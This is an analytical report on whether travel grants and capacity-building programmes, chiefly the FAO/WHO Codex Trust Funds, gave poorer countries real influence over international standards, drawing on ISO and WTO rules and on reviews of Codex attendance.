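# Whether participation funding gives poorer countries real influence over technical AI safety standards

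## What do participation programmes pay for, and what would count as influence?

Participation funding is money or help that lets poorer countries take part in writing international standards. It pays for delegates' travel, pairs inexperienced standards bodies with experienced ones, trains officials, and supports the offices at home that prepare a country's position. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets food standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most of industry, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have each run such programmes for about two decades. The usual argument for this funding is that a country that helps write a rule should end up with one that suits it better. However, attendance is much easier to fund and to count than influence over the rule.

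Some of these organisations now also write standards for artificial intelligence. In 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical engineering, published ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI. A technical AI safety standard is a published document that sets requirements or test methods for the safety, robustness or risk management of AI systems. Some of its clauses may set measurable requirements that can be tested, while others may only require a process to be in place.

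"Poorer countries" here means low- and middle-income countries. Most of the older literature uses "developing countries" instead. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), members claim that status for themselves, and it includes Brazil and China as well as Burundi.

### Why a voluntary standard can bind

A technical standard sets out the characteristics against which people can evaluate a product, process or service. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) gives the example of the shipping container, which has standards for its overall dimensions, corner fittings, seals and strength tests. Because of these standards, a container from one country fits a crane in another. As of 2010, ISO and IEC together accounted for about 85 per cent of international product standards.

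Publishing a standard does not oblige anyone to follow it. Companies follow a standard because their customers ask for it or because a regulator has written it into law. *A Look Behind the Mirror*, Kurtz's 2007 article on trade law, describes how the ISO 9000 series on quality management became a de facto requirement for doing business in Europe.

Trade law gives governments a stronger reason to follow international standards, through two WTO agreements in force since 1995. One, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (the SPS agreement), covers food safety and animal and plant health. Under Article 3.1, governments must base their measures on international standards where these exist, and the preamble names Codex among the sources. Under Article 3.2, measures that conform to those standards are deemed necessary and presumed lawful. Article 3.3 still allows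 a government to choose stricter protection, but only with a scientific justification or a risk assessment.

Codex adopted its standard on growth hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions, so two delegations changing sides would have tied the vote. The standard later weighed heavily in a WTO ruling against the European Union's stricter rules on beef. As Kurtz recounts, the EU objected that the vote had been close and that members had cast it before they knew what legal force Codex standards would acquire. The panel rejected the argument because the SPS agreement refers to standards that Codex has established and sets no condition about the size of the majority.

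The other agreement, on technical barriers to trade (TBT), covers product rules in general. Article 2.4 (WTO, *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*) requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments keep some freedom to choose which standard to use and how to use it, and that this mix of obligation and freedom has caused friction in committee work, negotiations and disputes.

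In 2000 the WTO's TBT Committee, on which all members sit, agreed six principles that bodies should observe when writing international standards. The WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017) reprints them: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the "development dimension". The last of these comes closest in WTO law to a mandate for participation funding. It says that standards bodies should take account of the constraints on developing countries and look for "tangible ways" to help them take part, and that the process must not exclude them in practice. Technical assistance "may be appropriate". The wording is soft and sets no level of attendance or influence that a standards body must reach. The SPS agreement is no firmer. It requires members to play a full part in Codex and its sister bodies,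 but only "within the limits of their resources", which for a poor country may mean hardly taking part.

The principles have had some effect on procedure. ISO/IEC (2026) present the latest edition of their rulebook, the first single set of procedures for both organisations, as a way to safeguard all six. But WilmerHale, a law firm, notes the concern that the WTO's reliance on international standards may widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because the poorer ones lack the capacity to benefit. Kurtz also questions the legitimacy of this reliance, because trade law defers to bodies in which the countries that must adjust the most have the least say.

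### From proposal to published standard

Standards bodies differ in their rules, but the British AI Standards Hub finds the same six broad stages at ISO, the ITU and elsewhere. To illustrate them, suppose that a national standards body, which represents its country in ISO, wants an international standard for portable kits that measure lead in drinking water.

A proposal for a new standard goes to the relevant technical committee, whose full participants, called P-members, must vote and contribute. Observers, or O-members, have no such duty. According to ISO's public outline of the procedure, a simple majority of the P-members must approve the proposal, and at least five must promise active support and nominate experts. The ballot has traditionally lasted three months. Under the 2026 rules, in force since 5 October, a committee's chair may shorten it from twelve weeks to eight, according to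 a briefing by the Japanese standards organisations JISC/JSA (2026). A shorter ballot leaves a small ministry less time to notice a proposal, find out who at home cares about it, and respond.

A working group, a small set of experts led by a convenor, then writes the text. Its members act independently, with no duty to speak for their countries, and revise the draft until they agree. During drafting, one of them proposes that laboratories should test the kits in water at 20°C. If nobody present knows that well water in hot countries is much warmer, the figure will probably stay.

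When the experts have finished, the secretariat (the member that runs the committee's paperwork, timetable and drafts) sends a committee draft to the P-members for comment. The committee revises it until it reaches consensus on the technical content. Every ISO member then has three months to vote and comment on the next draft, which passes if two-thirds of the P-members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. In the final approval stage, members have two months to vote yes or no under the same thresholds, and if the draft passes, ISO publishes the standard. The 2026 rules give a project 36 months to reach that approval stage, so a country that wants to follow the lead kits to the end has to find people and money for up to three years.

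The three older bodies differ in who takes part. ISO's members are national standards bodies, some of them private organisations, and each full member has one vote. In 2007, by Kurtz's count, ISO had 103 full members, while 46 correspondent members and ten subscriber members, mostly from poorer or very small economies, had no vote. Codex's members are governments. They normally adopt standards by consensus, but a member can ask for a majority vote. ITU-T, the standards arm of the ITU, admits companies alongside governments. Its study groups work from written contributions, so a delegation that brings no paper gives the others little to discuss.

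### Decision making and decision shaping

Decision making is approving or rejecting a finished draft, by voting or by not objecting. Decision shaping is the earlier work of proposing the standard, supplying the data and drafting the text. The WTO's principle of openness covers both, because members should face no discrimination at any stage, from the proposal of new work through technical discussion and comments to voting. In practice, some stages allow much more influence than others. Experts choose the 20°C in the lead-kit standard while drafting it. A country that first sees the document at the final ballot can accept the standard with the wrong temperature or vote against having a standard at all.

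The voting rules tend to have the same effect. Standards Norway's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a course for Norwegian committee members, explains that a national body voting no at ISO must give technical reasons. Abstaining needs no reason, and Norway mostly abstains when it has no interest in the subject, no expert, or no agreement at home. If Norway votes yes in the comment round, it is also expected to vote yes at the end unless the text has changed substantially. So even a rich, well-organised country abstains on many votes, and a poorer one with fewer experts has more reason to. Under an older edition of ISO's rules, abstentions do not count, so in a hypothetical committee of 40 P-members, eight votes in favour and two against would approve a draft if the other 30 abstained.

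Kurtz concludes that the people who attend the technical meetings and help draft an ISO standard decide what it contains. Codex seems to work in much the same way. Kurtz cites evidence that its risk assessments have often relied on data from only 20 of its about 170 members. A country can therefore have a full vote in such a system without supplying any of the facts used to write the standard.

Still, a handful of extra delegations could have changed the result of the hormones vote. Votes can matter even when nobody casts them, because drafters who foresee a defeat have a reason to amend the text early. Having more delegates from poorer countries in the room might therefore shift a standard even if none of them drafts any of it. But that works only if they hold a common view and the drafters know it. If a delegation has no position because nobody at home has read the draft, its presence gives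 the drafters no reason to change the text.

### What the money buys

Travel grants are the simplest form of participation funding. They pay a delegate's fare or living costs at a meeting, and the ITU calls them fellowships. The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, set up a trust fund to bring delegates to Codex, and ISO's committee on developing countries has paid for officials to attend technical meetings. According to figures in Kurtz, 92 per cent of developed countries and 17 per cent of developing-country members were represented at the 1995 Oslo meeting that sent ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, forward to its vote. These figures are old and cover only one committee, but they show the gap in attendance that travel grants are meant to reduce.

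National capacity is a less visible part of what these programmes pay for. FAO's *Enhancing participation in Codex activities*, a training manual from the mid-2000s, warns that taking part means "more than getting on an airplane and travelling to a meeting". Each country needs a Codex contact point, an official who receives drafts from Rome, identifies the ministries, companies and consumer groups interested in each one, and sends them the papers. The contact point sets a deadline a week or two before Codex's own to leave time for editing and approval. Someone then drafts a national position, the government endorses it, and the contact point submits it as written comments where worthwhile. The manual sets a modest minimum of a quarter of one professional's time, a little more of a clerk's, and a working internet connection. Training courses teach this routine, and some have participants draft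 a position on a live issue, which the country can then submit.

Twinning formally pairs an experienced national standards body with a less experienced one. The partners sometimes share a committee's chair or secretariat, which involves the junior partner in setting timetables and handling drafts. Staff secondments and exchanges do something similar on a smaller scale, and the United States Studies Centre recommends more of both.

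Remote access removes the cost of travel. The United States Studies Centre urges standards bodies to hold hybrid meetings and try live translation, since the only official languages of ISO and IEC are English, French and Russian. Remote delegates still have to work across time zones, and they miss the informal bargaining outside the sessions. Regional groups let neighbouring countries with similar problems divide up the reading, agree on a position, and send one or two people to argue for it. The Pacific Area Standards Congress, for example, brings together standards bodies from 25 countries around the Pacific Rim.

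Budgets often combine two distinct purposes: helping a country comply with existing standards, by equipping laboratories or training inspectors, and helping it change what the next standard requires. Article 9 of the SPS agreement covers the first. Its technical assistance is meant to help exporting countries "adjust to, and comply with" the measures of their markets. Kurtz calls this a reactive strategy that offers little insight into how poorer countries might act on the content of standards. Donors also have their own aims. The United States Studies Centre recommends that standards bodies in countries like Australia and the United States give their neighbours long-term support, partly to bring those regions into closer alignment with global standards. The same publication quotes Australia's industry department as wanting international standards for critical technologies to reflect Australia's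 values and expertise. A delegate who travels at a donor's expense and supports the donor's draft may be serving both countries' interests, but that support should not be counted as influence for the poorer country.

The WTO's TBT Committee has asked more than once whether assistance works. In 2006 it invited standards bodies to report what they had done to ensure that developing countries could participate effectively. In 2012 it asked members to review the effectiveness of technical assistance in general. The WTO's compilation records that the committee reaffirmed the need for such a review in 2015.

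### A ladder of outcomes

Influence means a change in a standard's content, timing or existence that would not have happened without the country's action. Several lesser outcomes fall between funding a delegate's travel and gaining influence. The table lists them for the invented lead-kit standard.

| Outcome | What happens in the invented case | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attending | A delegate from a hot country sits in the committee meeting | Attendance lists |
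| Speaking or commenting | The delegate objects to testing at 20°C | Meeting reports, comment files |
| Supplying data or proposals | The country sends temperature readings from its wells and a redrafted clause | Dated contributions |
| Leading a group | One of its experts becomes convenor of the working group | Records of appointments |
| Changing the text | The standard requires tests at 20°C and at 35°C | Successive drafts, and grounds for thinking nobody else would have secured the change |

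Only the bottom row meets the definition, though getting a harmful standard dropped or delayed would also count. Countries need not move through the rows in order, since a well-argued written comment can change a clause without its author travelling. Leading a group gives less influence than it appears to if the convenor mostly reconciles other people's proposals, although convenors have considerable control over pace and agenda. According to JISC/JSA, the 2026 rules require the secretariat to hold an open call of at least six weeks when one of these posts falls vacant, and if there are rival candidates, the one with the most votes wins. This makes the posts a little easier to get, but a candidate still needs an employer who will spare the time.

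Codex provides at least one clear example of the last row. It was about to define couscous as a product made only from wheat, which would have excluded the couscous that people in sub-Saharan Africa make from other crops. Kurtz relates that a single representative from the region raised this fact, which the drafters had missed, late in the process, and the definition changed.

### A fuller room with the same text

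In this invented example, a standards body has 30 rich members and 120 poorer ones. Over some years of a travel programme, the attendance rate stays at 60 per cent among the rich members and rises from 17 to 27 per cent among the poorer ones, but no clause in any standard changes as a result.

| Invented figures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rich delegations present | 18 of 30 (60%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |
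| Poorer delegations present | about 20 of 120 (17%) | about 32 of 120 (27%) |
| Poorer countries' share of the room | 53% | 64% |
| Poorer members' attendance rate divided by the rich members' rate | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Clauses changed | 0 | 0 |

The programme's managers can correctly report that attendance by poorer countries rose by more than half and that their delegations now outnumber those of rich countries by 32 to 18. A critic can reply, also correctly, that a poorer member is still less than half as likely as a rich one to attend. Poorer countries are in the majority because there are four poorer members for every rich one. If both groups attended at the same rate, poorer countries would make up 80 per cent of delegations.

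How much influence 64 per cent of the vote gives poorer countries depends on the voting rule. It is enough for a simple majority but falls just short of two-thirds. If a text fails when more than a quarter of the votes are negative, the 18 rich delegations, with 36 per cent, could block any text. Suppose also that 13 of the 15 experts in the working group came from rich members both before and after the programme. The money would then have funded participation in decision making without changing rich members' share of the drafting group.

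### Why influence is hard to attribute

Real programmes are harder to judge than this, because nobody can simply stipulate that the text did not change on their account.

The countries that win grants tend to be better organised to begin with. According to FAO's manual, a country seeking money from the Codex trust fund should have a contact point and had to demonstrate coordination among its government bodies. Those conditions are sensible, but they mean that recipients already had the offices that produce good comments, and might have commented more in the following years without a grant. The effects of economic growth could also be credited to grants, as they would probably have been in China's case if it had been receiving travel grants. The United States Studies Centre, studying ISO and IEC over two decades, found that China had multiplied its leadership positions between five and seventeen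 times, and attributed this mainly to its economic growth and rising innovation.

A second difficulty is that bodies that work by consensus treat silence as consent. A delegation that says nothing may have agreed with the draft, failed to understand it, or settled its objection informally the day before, and the minutes will look the same in each case. Counting interventions therefore misses some real influence, while counting the adopted standards that a country did not oppose greatly overstates its influence.

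Accepted comments are better evidence, up to a point. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a funded country submits 50 comments on a draft and the committee accepts 40, a success rate of 80 per cent. If 37 of the 40 correct spelling, numbering or terminology, only three change what somebody has to do. If larger members also asked for two of those three, the country can claim one. A count can also become a target. According to the United States Studies Centre, Chinese authorities have offered companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many experts they send or how many proposals they submit, which rewards volume regardless of quality.

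The records are also thin. Working-group members at ISO serve as individuals, so the text they draft is not attributed to a country. The United States Studies Centre has called on standards bodies to publish better data on votes, proposals and levels of contribution, partly to help researchers see how states influence the outcome. Outsiders can currently find more information on attendance and leadership posts, which is one reason studies rely on those measures.

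A convincing comparison would need a record, from before the first grant, of how often each country attended, commented and secured the changes it wanted. It would compare funded countries with similar ones that narrowly missed out on a grant or received one some years later. Reviewers who did not know which countries were funded would separate substantive comments from editorial ones and trace the substantive ones through successive drafts. If funded countries went from one accepted substantive comment a year to four, while the comparison group went from one to three, the programme's apparent effect would be one extra comment a year. Looking only at the recipients would give an estimate of three. Even this design can be biased, because countries in one committee affect each other. If a funded delegate speaks for a whole region, unfunded neighbours gain too, and the comparison understates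 the grant's effect.

Where no comparison group exists, the next best evidence is a dated record of changes to a single clause: the earlier draft, the country's proposal, the other members' positions, and the later draft. This record can show that a country changed the text. Crediting the grant also requires some reason to believe that, without the money, the country would have sent nobody and written nothing.

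## What did a decade of paid travel change in Codex?

FAO and WHO ran the first Codex Trust Fund from 2004 to 2015. The fund helped 2,359 participants from developing countries and transition economies (those moving from central planning to markets) attend Codex meetings, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. The number of poorer countries at these meetings rose after the fund opened, and its grants probably explain a good part of the rise. The evidence that those countries gained influence over the standards is much weaker, and most of it dates from the fund's first six years.

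### What the fund set out to do

The fund was meant to get more countries to routinely send delegations to the Codex meetings that mattered to them, more to prepare and present national positions, and more to supply scientific or technical advice for the standards. Paying for travel directly supports only the first of these.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Trust Fund for Participation of Developing Countries in Codex Standard-Setting Procedures* records members' debate over the plan in 2003. Wim van Eck, who chaired the FAO/WHO group designing the fund, explained that the plan's output on scientific advice meant helping countries take part in writing the standards. It did not concern the joint expert committees, the independent panels that assess food additives, pesticides and microbes for Codex.

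Delegations argued for much longer about eligibility. Several objected to using the World Bank's list of countries, which they thought misrepresented their situation and discriminated against some of them. Others wanted the money to go mainly to the least developed countries. The cost of taking part in Codex was also about to grow, because most delegations wanted the Codex Alimentarius Commission to meet every year. Many of them told the Commission that the fund, or some other source, would have to help cover the extra cost.

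FAO and WHO planned to invite applications once the fund had $500,000. By December 2009 it had received about $9.3 million from 14 member states and the European Union, according to *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*, a review by Slorach, Kedera and colleagues that FAO commissioned in late 2009. The fund therefore spent at most about $8,000 on travel for each person it had sent to a meeting by then.

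The fund sorted countries into three groups by income, and a country's group determined its share of the money and how long it would receive support.

| Group | Eligible countries, 2010 | Of these, Latin American and Caribbean | Years of support | Planned share of the fund | Share of funded participants, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least developed and other low-income | 59 | 1 | 7 | 60% | 80% |
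| Lower-middle-income | 30 | 3 | 5 | 30% | 16% |
| Upper-middle-income | 27 | 10 | 3–4 | 10% | 4% |

Under the planned split, a lower-middle-income country would have received about as much as a low-income one. In practice, low-income countries had about two and a half times as many funded participants per country as lower-middle-income countries, and about nine times as many as upper-middle-income countries. These ratios are approximate because they compare participants in 2009 with the country groups for 2010.

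FAO and WHO intended the grants to be temporary. Countries had to match a growing share of the cost, and at the end of the period in the table they "graduated" and lost all support.

The grants also came with conditions. A country's Codex contact point had to rank the meetings it wanted to attend, describe how its delegates would prepare, and consult ministries and other interested groups at home. Each delegate had to send the fund a report within a month of the meeting, and a country that failed to report could become ineligible for funding the following year. The fund did not pay for staff or laboratories, so apart from a little training, these conditions were its main way of encouraging countries to develop national positions.

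Members still disagreed about that limit in 2005, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *FAO/WHO Project and Trust Fund for Enhanced Participation in Codex*. Some wanted the fund to strengthen contact points and national committees, while others wanted it to pay only for participation in meetings. WHO's representative replied that the fund would cover training, because some donors had asked for it, but that funding for capacity building in general should come from other sources.

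### More delegations, but few where the drafting happens

Codex develops standards in a similar way to ISO. A member or a working group usually prepares the draft, and a committee revises it after each of two rounds of written comments. The Commission then adopts it.

Slorach and colleagues report the results of an analysis, prepared for a 2009 Codex committee session, of attendance at Codex meetings from January 2000 to December 2008. This period covers the four years before the fund began operating and the first five years of its grants. The general subject committees in the table deal with matters common to many foods, such as hygiene and labelling.

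| Meeting | Developing members | Industrialised members |
|---|---|---|
| Commission sessions, 2001–2008 | 57 to 101 delegations | 29 to 36 delegations |
| General subject committees, 2000–2003 | 17% attended | 60–70% attended |
| General subject committees, 2006–2008 | 25–27% attended | 60–70% attended |
| Separately held working groups, 2008 | under 10% attended | 30–45% attended |

Before the fund, developing members were about a quarter as likely as industrialised ones to attend a general subject committee. By 2006–2008 they were about 40 per cent as likely. The share of developing members attending rose by eight to ten percentage points, and since Codex had between 110 and 130 of them, this meant roughly ten more delegations at an average meeting. The two groups sent similar numbers of delegations to these committees until 2003, but developing members were clearly in the majority from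 2004–05.

Fewer countries, both industrialised and developing, attended the committees on single products, and the gap between the two groups varied by product. Between 50 and 65 per cent of industrialised members attended the committees on meat hygiene and on milk, compared with generally under 15 per cent of developing members. Relatively many countries from both groups attended the fish committee.

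Developing members were most numerous at the Commission, which approves finished texts, and least numerous in the working groups that help write them. Limited funding may have contributed to this pattern. By December 2009 the fund had supported 1,168 participants from 129 countries, or about one and a half per country per year. FAO's *Report on Codex Alimentarius and Food Safety in the Region* (2010) counted 38 Codex meetings in the two years to July 2009, or about 19 a year. A ministry that can afford to attend only one or two of them has good reason to choose the Commission, where every subject comes up. But West African countries attended a few committees, including those on pesticide residues and fish, at about the same rate as the Commission.

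Slorach and colleagues attribute the overall rise largely to the fund. The timing supports this, and so does the steady attendance of industrialised members. If Codex had become more important to everyone, their attendance might have risen too. But other donors also paid for participation. Britain's aid ministry supported Ghana's participation in six Codex meetings in 2002, before the fund existed, and the European Commission financed a separate project to help African countries take part in Codex and similar bodies. Nestlé paid for Malian delegates in 2008, five years after a WHO committee had advised against taking company money for the fund.

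The number of funded participants also overstates how many countries attended because of the fund. Most West African countries sent two delegates, one paid for by the government and one by the fund. If the government would have sent its delegate anyway, the country would have counted as present without the grant. The second delegate may still have been useful, for example by following a working group while the first sat in the main meeting, but attendance rates don't measure that.

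### What the delegates brought with them

Slorach and colleagues also judged the fund against its three intended outputs. In December 2009 and January 2010, three of the four consultants visited three countries in East Africa, four in West Africa and three in Latin America. They interviewed officials and others involved in food standards, using a common questionnaire, and also drew on documents from FAO, WHO and elsewhere.

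This was a reasonable way to learn why officials struggle to take part in Codex, though none of the ten countries was in Asia, the Pacific or the Near East. But it could not reliably isolate the effect of a grant, because the consultants did not compare recipients with similar countries that had not received one. The review was also not fully independent, since FAO and WHO ran the fund together, FAO commissioned the review, and both commented on drafts.

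It concluded that by December 2009 the fund had achieved its aim on attendance, made some progress on national positions, and achieved little on scientific advice.

Some of the evidence on national positions came from the recipient countries, many of which wrote in their reports to the fund that going to meetings had improved how they handled Codex work at home. They may well have been right, but a country hoping for another grant had a reason to sound positive. Handling Codex work well at home could also have led countries to attend more meetings. Slorach and colleagues suggest that Ghana and Mali attended often because their contact points worked well, while Burkina Faso, which was eligible for the same kind of help, rarely came.

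The weak result on scientific advice is easier to explain. Industrialised countries still supplied most of the data behind Codex standards and most of the experts who assessed the risks. As van Eck read the fund's aims, it was responsible for addressing the shortage of data from poorer countries, but not the shortage of their experts on the joint panels. Countries need laboratories, trained analysts and sampling programmes to produce data, but the fund's rules excluded capacity building within countries, apart from Codex training. The fund therefore had little means of reaching the goal that FAO and WHO had set for it.

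Slorach and colleagues conclude from this that developing countries played a very important part in Codex decision making but a relatively small one in decision shaping. The sources of data and experts, and the low attendance at working groups, directly support the conclusion about decision shaping. The conclusion about decision making is based on the number of delegations at the Commission and its practice of adopting standards by consensus. A majority could use that position to block a draft it disliked, but we cannot tell from the attendance figures how often developing members did so.

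Developing countries also differed widely from one another. Some of the larger food exporters already proposed new standards and backed their positions with data, but the consultants judged that the poorest countries would need many years of support before they could take an active part.

Travel money might still help countries shape decisions if absent countries struggle to be heard. Officials complained to the consultants that committees ignored written comments from countries that had sent nobody. Slorach and colleagues suspected that some of these officials were actually disappointed that a committee had considered and rejected their comments, but still recommended that FAO and WHO require chairs to give such comments due consideration. FAO says that committees do take written comments into account, but that a country has to be present to deal with other delegations and respond as a text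 changes. A grant therefore helps most when a country already has a position but cannot afford to send someone to defend it.

### When the money stopped

Graduation is a rough test of what the grants did. A country that attended only because the fund paid should have stopped coming when the payments ended. By early 2010, 23 countries had graduated, including 16 of the 33 Codex members in Latin America and the Caribbean. Slorach and colleagues found that attendance had fallen in some of these countries.

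The regional figures show no general collapse in attendance. FAO found that 58 per cent of Latin American and Caribbean members attended the Commission in 2006, 61 per cent in 2007, 67 per cent in 2008 and 58 per cent in 2009. The 2009 drop amounts to three countries. But these figures mix graduates with countries that still had grants, and a ministry short of money would probably cut other Codex meetings before the Commission. Attendance was much lower in the committees and task forces that prepare standards, where an average of about seven of the region's 33 members came to each meeting between September 2007 and May 2008.

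Uruguay kept attending after it graduated from the fund, partly with its own money and partly with another donor's. A national technical laboratory paid for Uruguay's contact point to go to two Commission sessions, and the national meat institute paid for government experts to attend specialised committees. Uruguayan representatives went to meetings on fresh produce and food hygiene with money from the United States Department of Agriculture. The meat institute's role suggests that domestic money may be easiest to find where a country has an industry with something at stake, and harder to find for subjects such as food additives or contaminants.

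Whether Uruguay's case counts in the fund's favour depends on what the country would have done without the grants. Several years of funded attendance may have persuaded Uruguayan institutions that Codex was worth their own money. Or they may have been willing to pay from the start, in which case the grants mostly saved them an expense. The result is clearer for the countries whose attendance fell. The fund paid for them to attend but did not create a lasting commitment to pay their own way.

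Neither outcome is strong evidence about the poorest countries, because the first graduates came mainly from the better-off recipients, which had shorter periods of support and more money of their own. A low-income country that joined in 2004 could expect seven years of grants, until about 2011. Slorach and colleagues urged FAO and WHO to monitor what happened as more countries graduated, and to change the matching rules if attendance fell markedly.

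The fund's income thresholds would allow a better test. Two neighbouring countries with nearly the same income could have fallen into different groups and lost their support two years apart. Codex's published participant lists would show whether their attendance diverged.

### The Latin American objection

Latin American and Caribbean members had challenged the fund's rules well before the 2010 review. At a regional meeting in Acapulco in November 2008, Costa Rica presented the findings of a working group on the fund. According to FAO's summary, the group argued that the income classification had favoured other regions from the beginning, and that Latin American countries were losing their grants while they were still developing countries. It also argued that Codex could not claim its standards were universal unless its members took part in writing them on equal terms.

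Delegations also complained about how WHO ran the fund. They said that late travel approvals had repeatedly doubled air fares and that the small staff in Geneva answered slowly. They wanted the fund to stop paying for capacity building and concentrate on getting people to meetings. The regional committee fully supported the working group's proposals.

FAO's representative replied that the criteria reflected the donors' wish to help the countries in greatest need, especially those that could not otherwise attend. When Mexico raised the region's concerns again at the Commission in 2009, WHO's representative said that the 60/30/10 split dated from the start of the project and that donors had given money on that basis. Both organisations left any change to a mid-term review.

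The disagreement was about what a grant was for. Mali had a stronger claim than Uruguay if the aim was to bring in countries that could not otherwise come, but a country with a working national committee and a large export industry might have made better use of the seat if the aim was to change what standards say. Some delegations in Acapulco leaned towards the second view when they asked the fund to consider "effective participation" and the steps countries had taken to align their own rules with Codex. But the countries best able to use a seat can often pay for it themselves. Brazil attended 35 of the 38 meetings in FAO's count, so a grant could hardly have raised its attendance much.

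When the Codex Secretariat told the same delegations that it was completing an analysis of the previous 12 months, they reasonably replied that this was too short a period. They said that the study should assess the fund's effect by including at least one or two years from before it existed. The attendance analysis that went to a Codex committee the following spring covered four years before the grants began, starting in 2000, so it could show that developing members' attendance had risen afterwards. But the results that Slorach and colleagues took from it count only who was present, and they compare developing with industrialised members rather than funded with unfunded countries.

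### The record after 2009

An independent team carried out a mid-term review of the fund between November 2009 and March 2010 to assess the fund's performance and recommend a direction for its remaining six years. Slorach and colleagues describe the team's task, but they were writing during the review, so their assessment does not draw on its findings.

A final evaluation took place between June 2014 and February 2015. According to WHO (2015), it was meant to judge how the fund had worked and what it had achieved after ten and a half years. WHO's summary does not include the evaluation's methods or conclusions. The decision to launch a successor in 2016, with a focus on national capacity instead of wider attendance, does not show what the evaluators concluded about effective participation.

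The fund supported 1,168 participants in its first six years and 1,191 in its last six, so the pace of travel hardly changed. Training grew much faster. About 200 people had been trained by the end of 2009, and Codex Alimentarius puts the final number at more than 1,100. If both counts define training in the same way, more than 80 per cent of it took place in the fund's last six years. The training may have improved what delegates said at meetings, but the number of trainees cannot show whether it did.

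Later figures from one committee suggest that the poorest countries still rarely took part in the technical work. Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2021), in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children*, examined attendance at the Codex nutrition committee from 2015 to 2019. On average, 68 of the 189 members sent a delegation each year. About 30 of those delegations came from high-income countries and fewer than five from low-income ones, and the proportions barely changed over the five years. Low- and middle-income countries together made up about 55 per cent of the delegations, but most of these came from middle-income countries. The low-income countries that had first claim on the fund's money accounted for about 7 per cent.

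## Did building national capacity work better than paying for travel?

In January 2016 FAO and WHO replaced the travel fund with a second Codex Trust Fund, which paid mainly for projects inside countries. It started 43 projects involving 62 countries before it ran short of money. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* credits these projects with more work proposals, national positions and data from poorer countries. If that is right, the second fund brought countries closer to real influence than travel grants had. But the source gives no figures to support the claim, and FAO's earlier projects of the same kind sometimes had little lasting effect.

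### Why FAO and WHO changed the model

The first fund had increased attendance but did little to increase the scientific data that poorer countries supplied. When the successor fund launched, Codex Alimentarius announced a shift from widening participation to building "strong, solid and sustainable national capacity". Travel funding pays for one meeting at a time, but a working Codex office can keep producing comments after a grant ends.

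Latin American and Caribbean members had asked for the opposite in 2008. But all member countries agreed to the proposal for the new fund when it went to the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 2015, according to WHO's *Codex Trust Fund-2* (2015).

Countries could apply alone or in groups, and successful applicants received support for up to three years. FAO and WHO estimated that helping every eligible country at least once over 12 years would cost $3.3 million a year, or about $40 million in total. The first fund had raised roughly $1.5 million a year in its first six years, so the plan depended on donors giving about twice as much.

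The application process probably favoured countries that were already fairly well organised. Slorach and colleagues warned in 2010 that many developing countries needed expert help just to set their priorities and write a funding application. A ministry without a functioning Codex office was therefore poorly equipped to apply for the money to create one. Group applications may have eased this, because a better-organised neighbour could do some of the paperwork.

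### What the projects did

Much of the work consisted of training, workshops and study visits. In July 2025 Zambian officials spent three days learning to use Codex's electronic tools, and the East African Community trained people to teach others how to generate and submit data for Codex standards. Tanzania presented policy briefs on food safety to senior decision makers. Uzbekistan's national Codex committee visited Germany, and Kazakhstan held workshops in eight regions.

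These activities addressed obstacles that Slorach and colleagues had identified, including weak political interest, poor coordination between ministries and a lack of data. But attendance at workshops is no better evidence of influence than attendance at Codex meetings. It is more useful to measure what a country sends to Codex afterwards, such as proposals for new work, written positions and data.

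Codex Alimentarius reports that participation grew in all three respects, but it gives no numbers, baseline or comparison with countries that had no project. This statement and the success stories that FAO and WHO publish about individual countries do not come from an independent evaluator.

Burkina Faso, which had rarely attended Codex meetings under the first fund, illustrates the difficulty. In September 2025 Codex published an account of the "significant impact" of the country's project by Sansan Cyrille Régis Kambire, the former head of its Codex contact point. That same month, Kambire co-wrote another Codex article as a member of FAO's regional office for Africa. Kambire probably knew the project better than a visiting evaluator would have, but had joined FAO, one of the two organisations that ran the fund. Burkina Faso's contact point also had to manage without Kambire.

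Bhutan took part in the fund's first group project, with India and Nepal, from 2019. In FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon*, Dechen Wangmo, head of Bhutan's food quality and safety division, credits the project with turning the country from a passive participant into one that takes leading roles. Bhutan later proposed a standard for large cardamom and chaired the group that drafted it.

It is harder to say how much of this the project caused. With FAO's help, Bhutan's laboratory staff had already trained in Bangkok for more than two months before 2010, and its Codex contact point had gone to Canberra to study food import controls. The second fund may have received credit for capacity that several programmes had built over more than a decade. Or the earlier training may have had little effect on Bhutan's role in Codex until the group project brought the country together with two neighbours that grew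 the same crop. Wangmo's account fits the second explanation better, although the interview also included thanks to the fund's donors and encouragement to keep giving.

### What happened after earlier projects ended

FAO had been trying to build national capacity for Codex long before the second fund. Between 1995 and 2009 it ran 52 direct assistance projects and 71 separate workshops. It also helped 17 countries set up national Codex committees, which bring together ministries, companies and consumer groups to agree on a position.

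Slorach and colleagues call these efforts extensive but say that their lasting effect is "often unknown" and may sometimes be negligible. Some governments never acted on FAO's recommendations. In other countries, large projects achieved all their stated objectives, but the contact points or national committees deteriorated after the projects ended. An evaluation at the end of such a project would have missed this decline.

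The review blames inadequate funding, changes of government and political pressures that undermined cooperation between ministries. Trained officials also moved to other jobs because they had little incentive to stay. A three-year grant can do little about most of these problems. The review suggests training a small core of officials to a high standard instead of offering courses to many employees. That might produce better comments, but a country would lose more of its expertise if two or three people left.

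This part of the review drew heavily on FAO's own account of its work, so the criticism is unlikely to reflect hostility to the programme. The review does not report how many of the 17 committees survived or for how long, so it shows that capacity can disappear quickly but not how often this happens.

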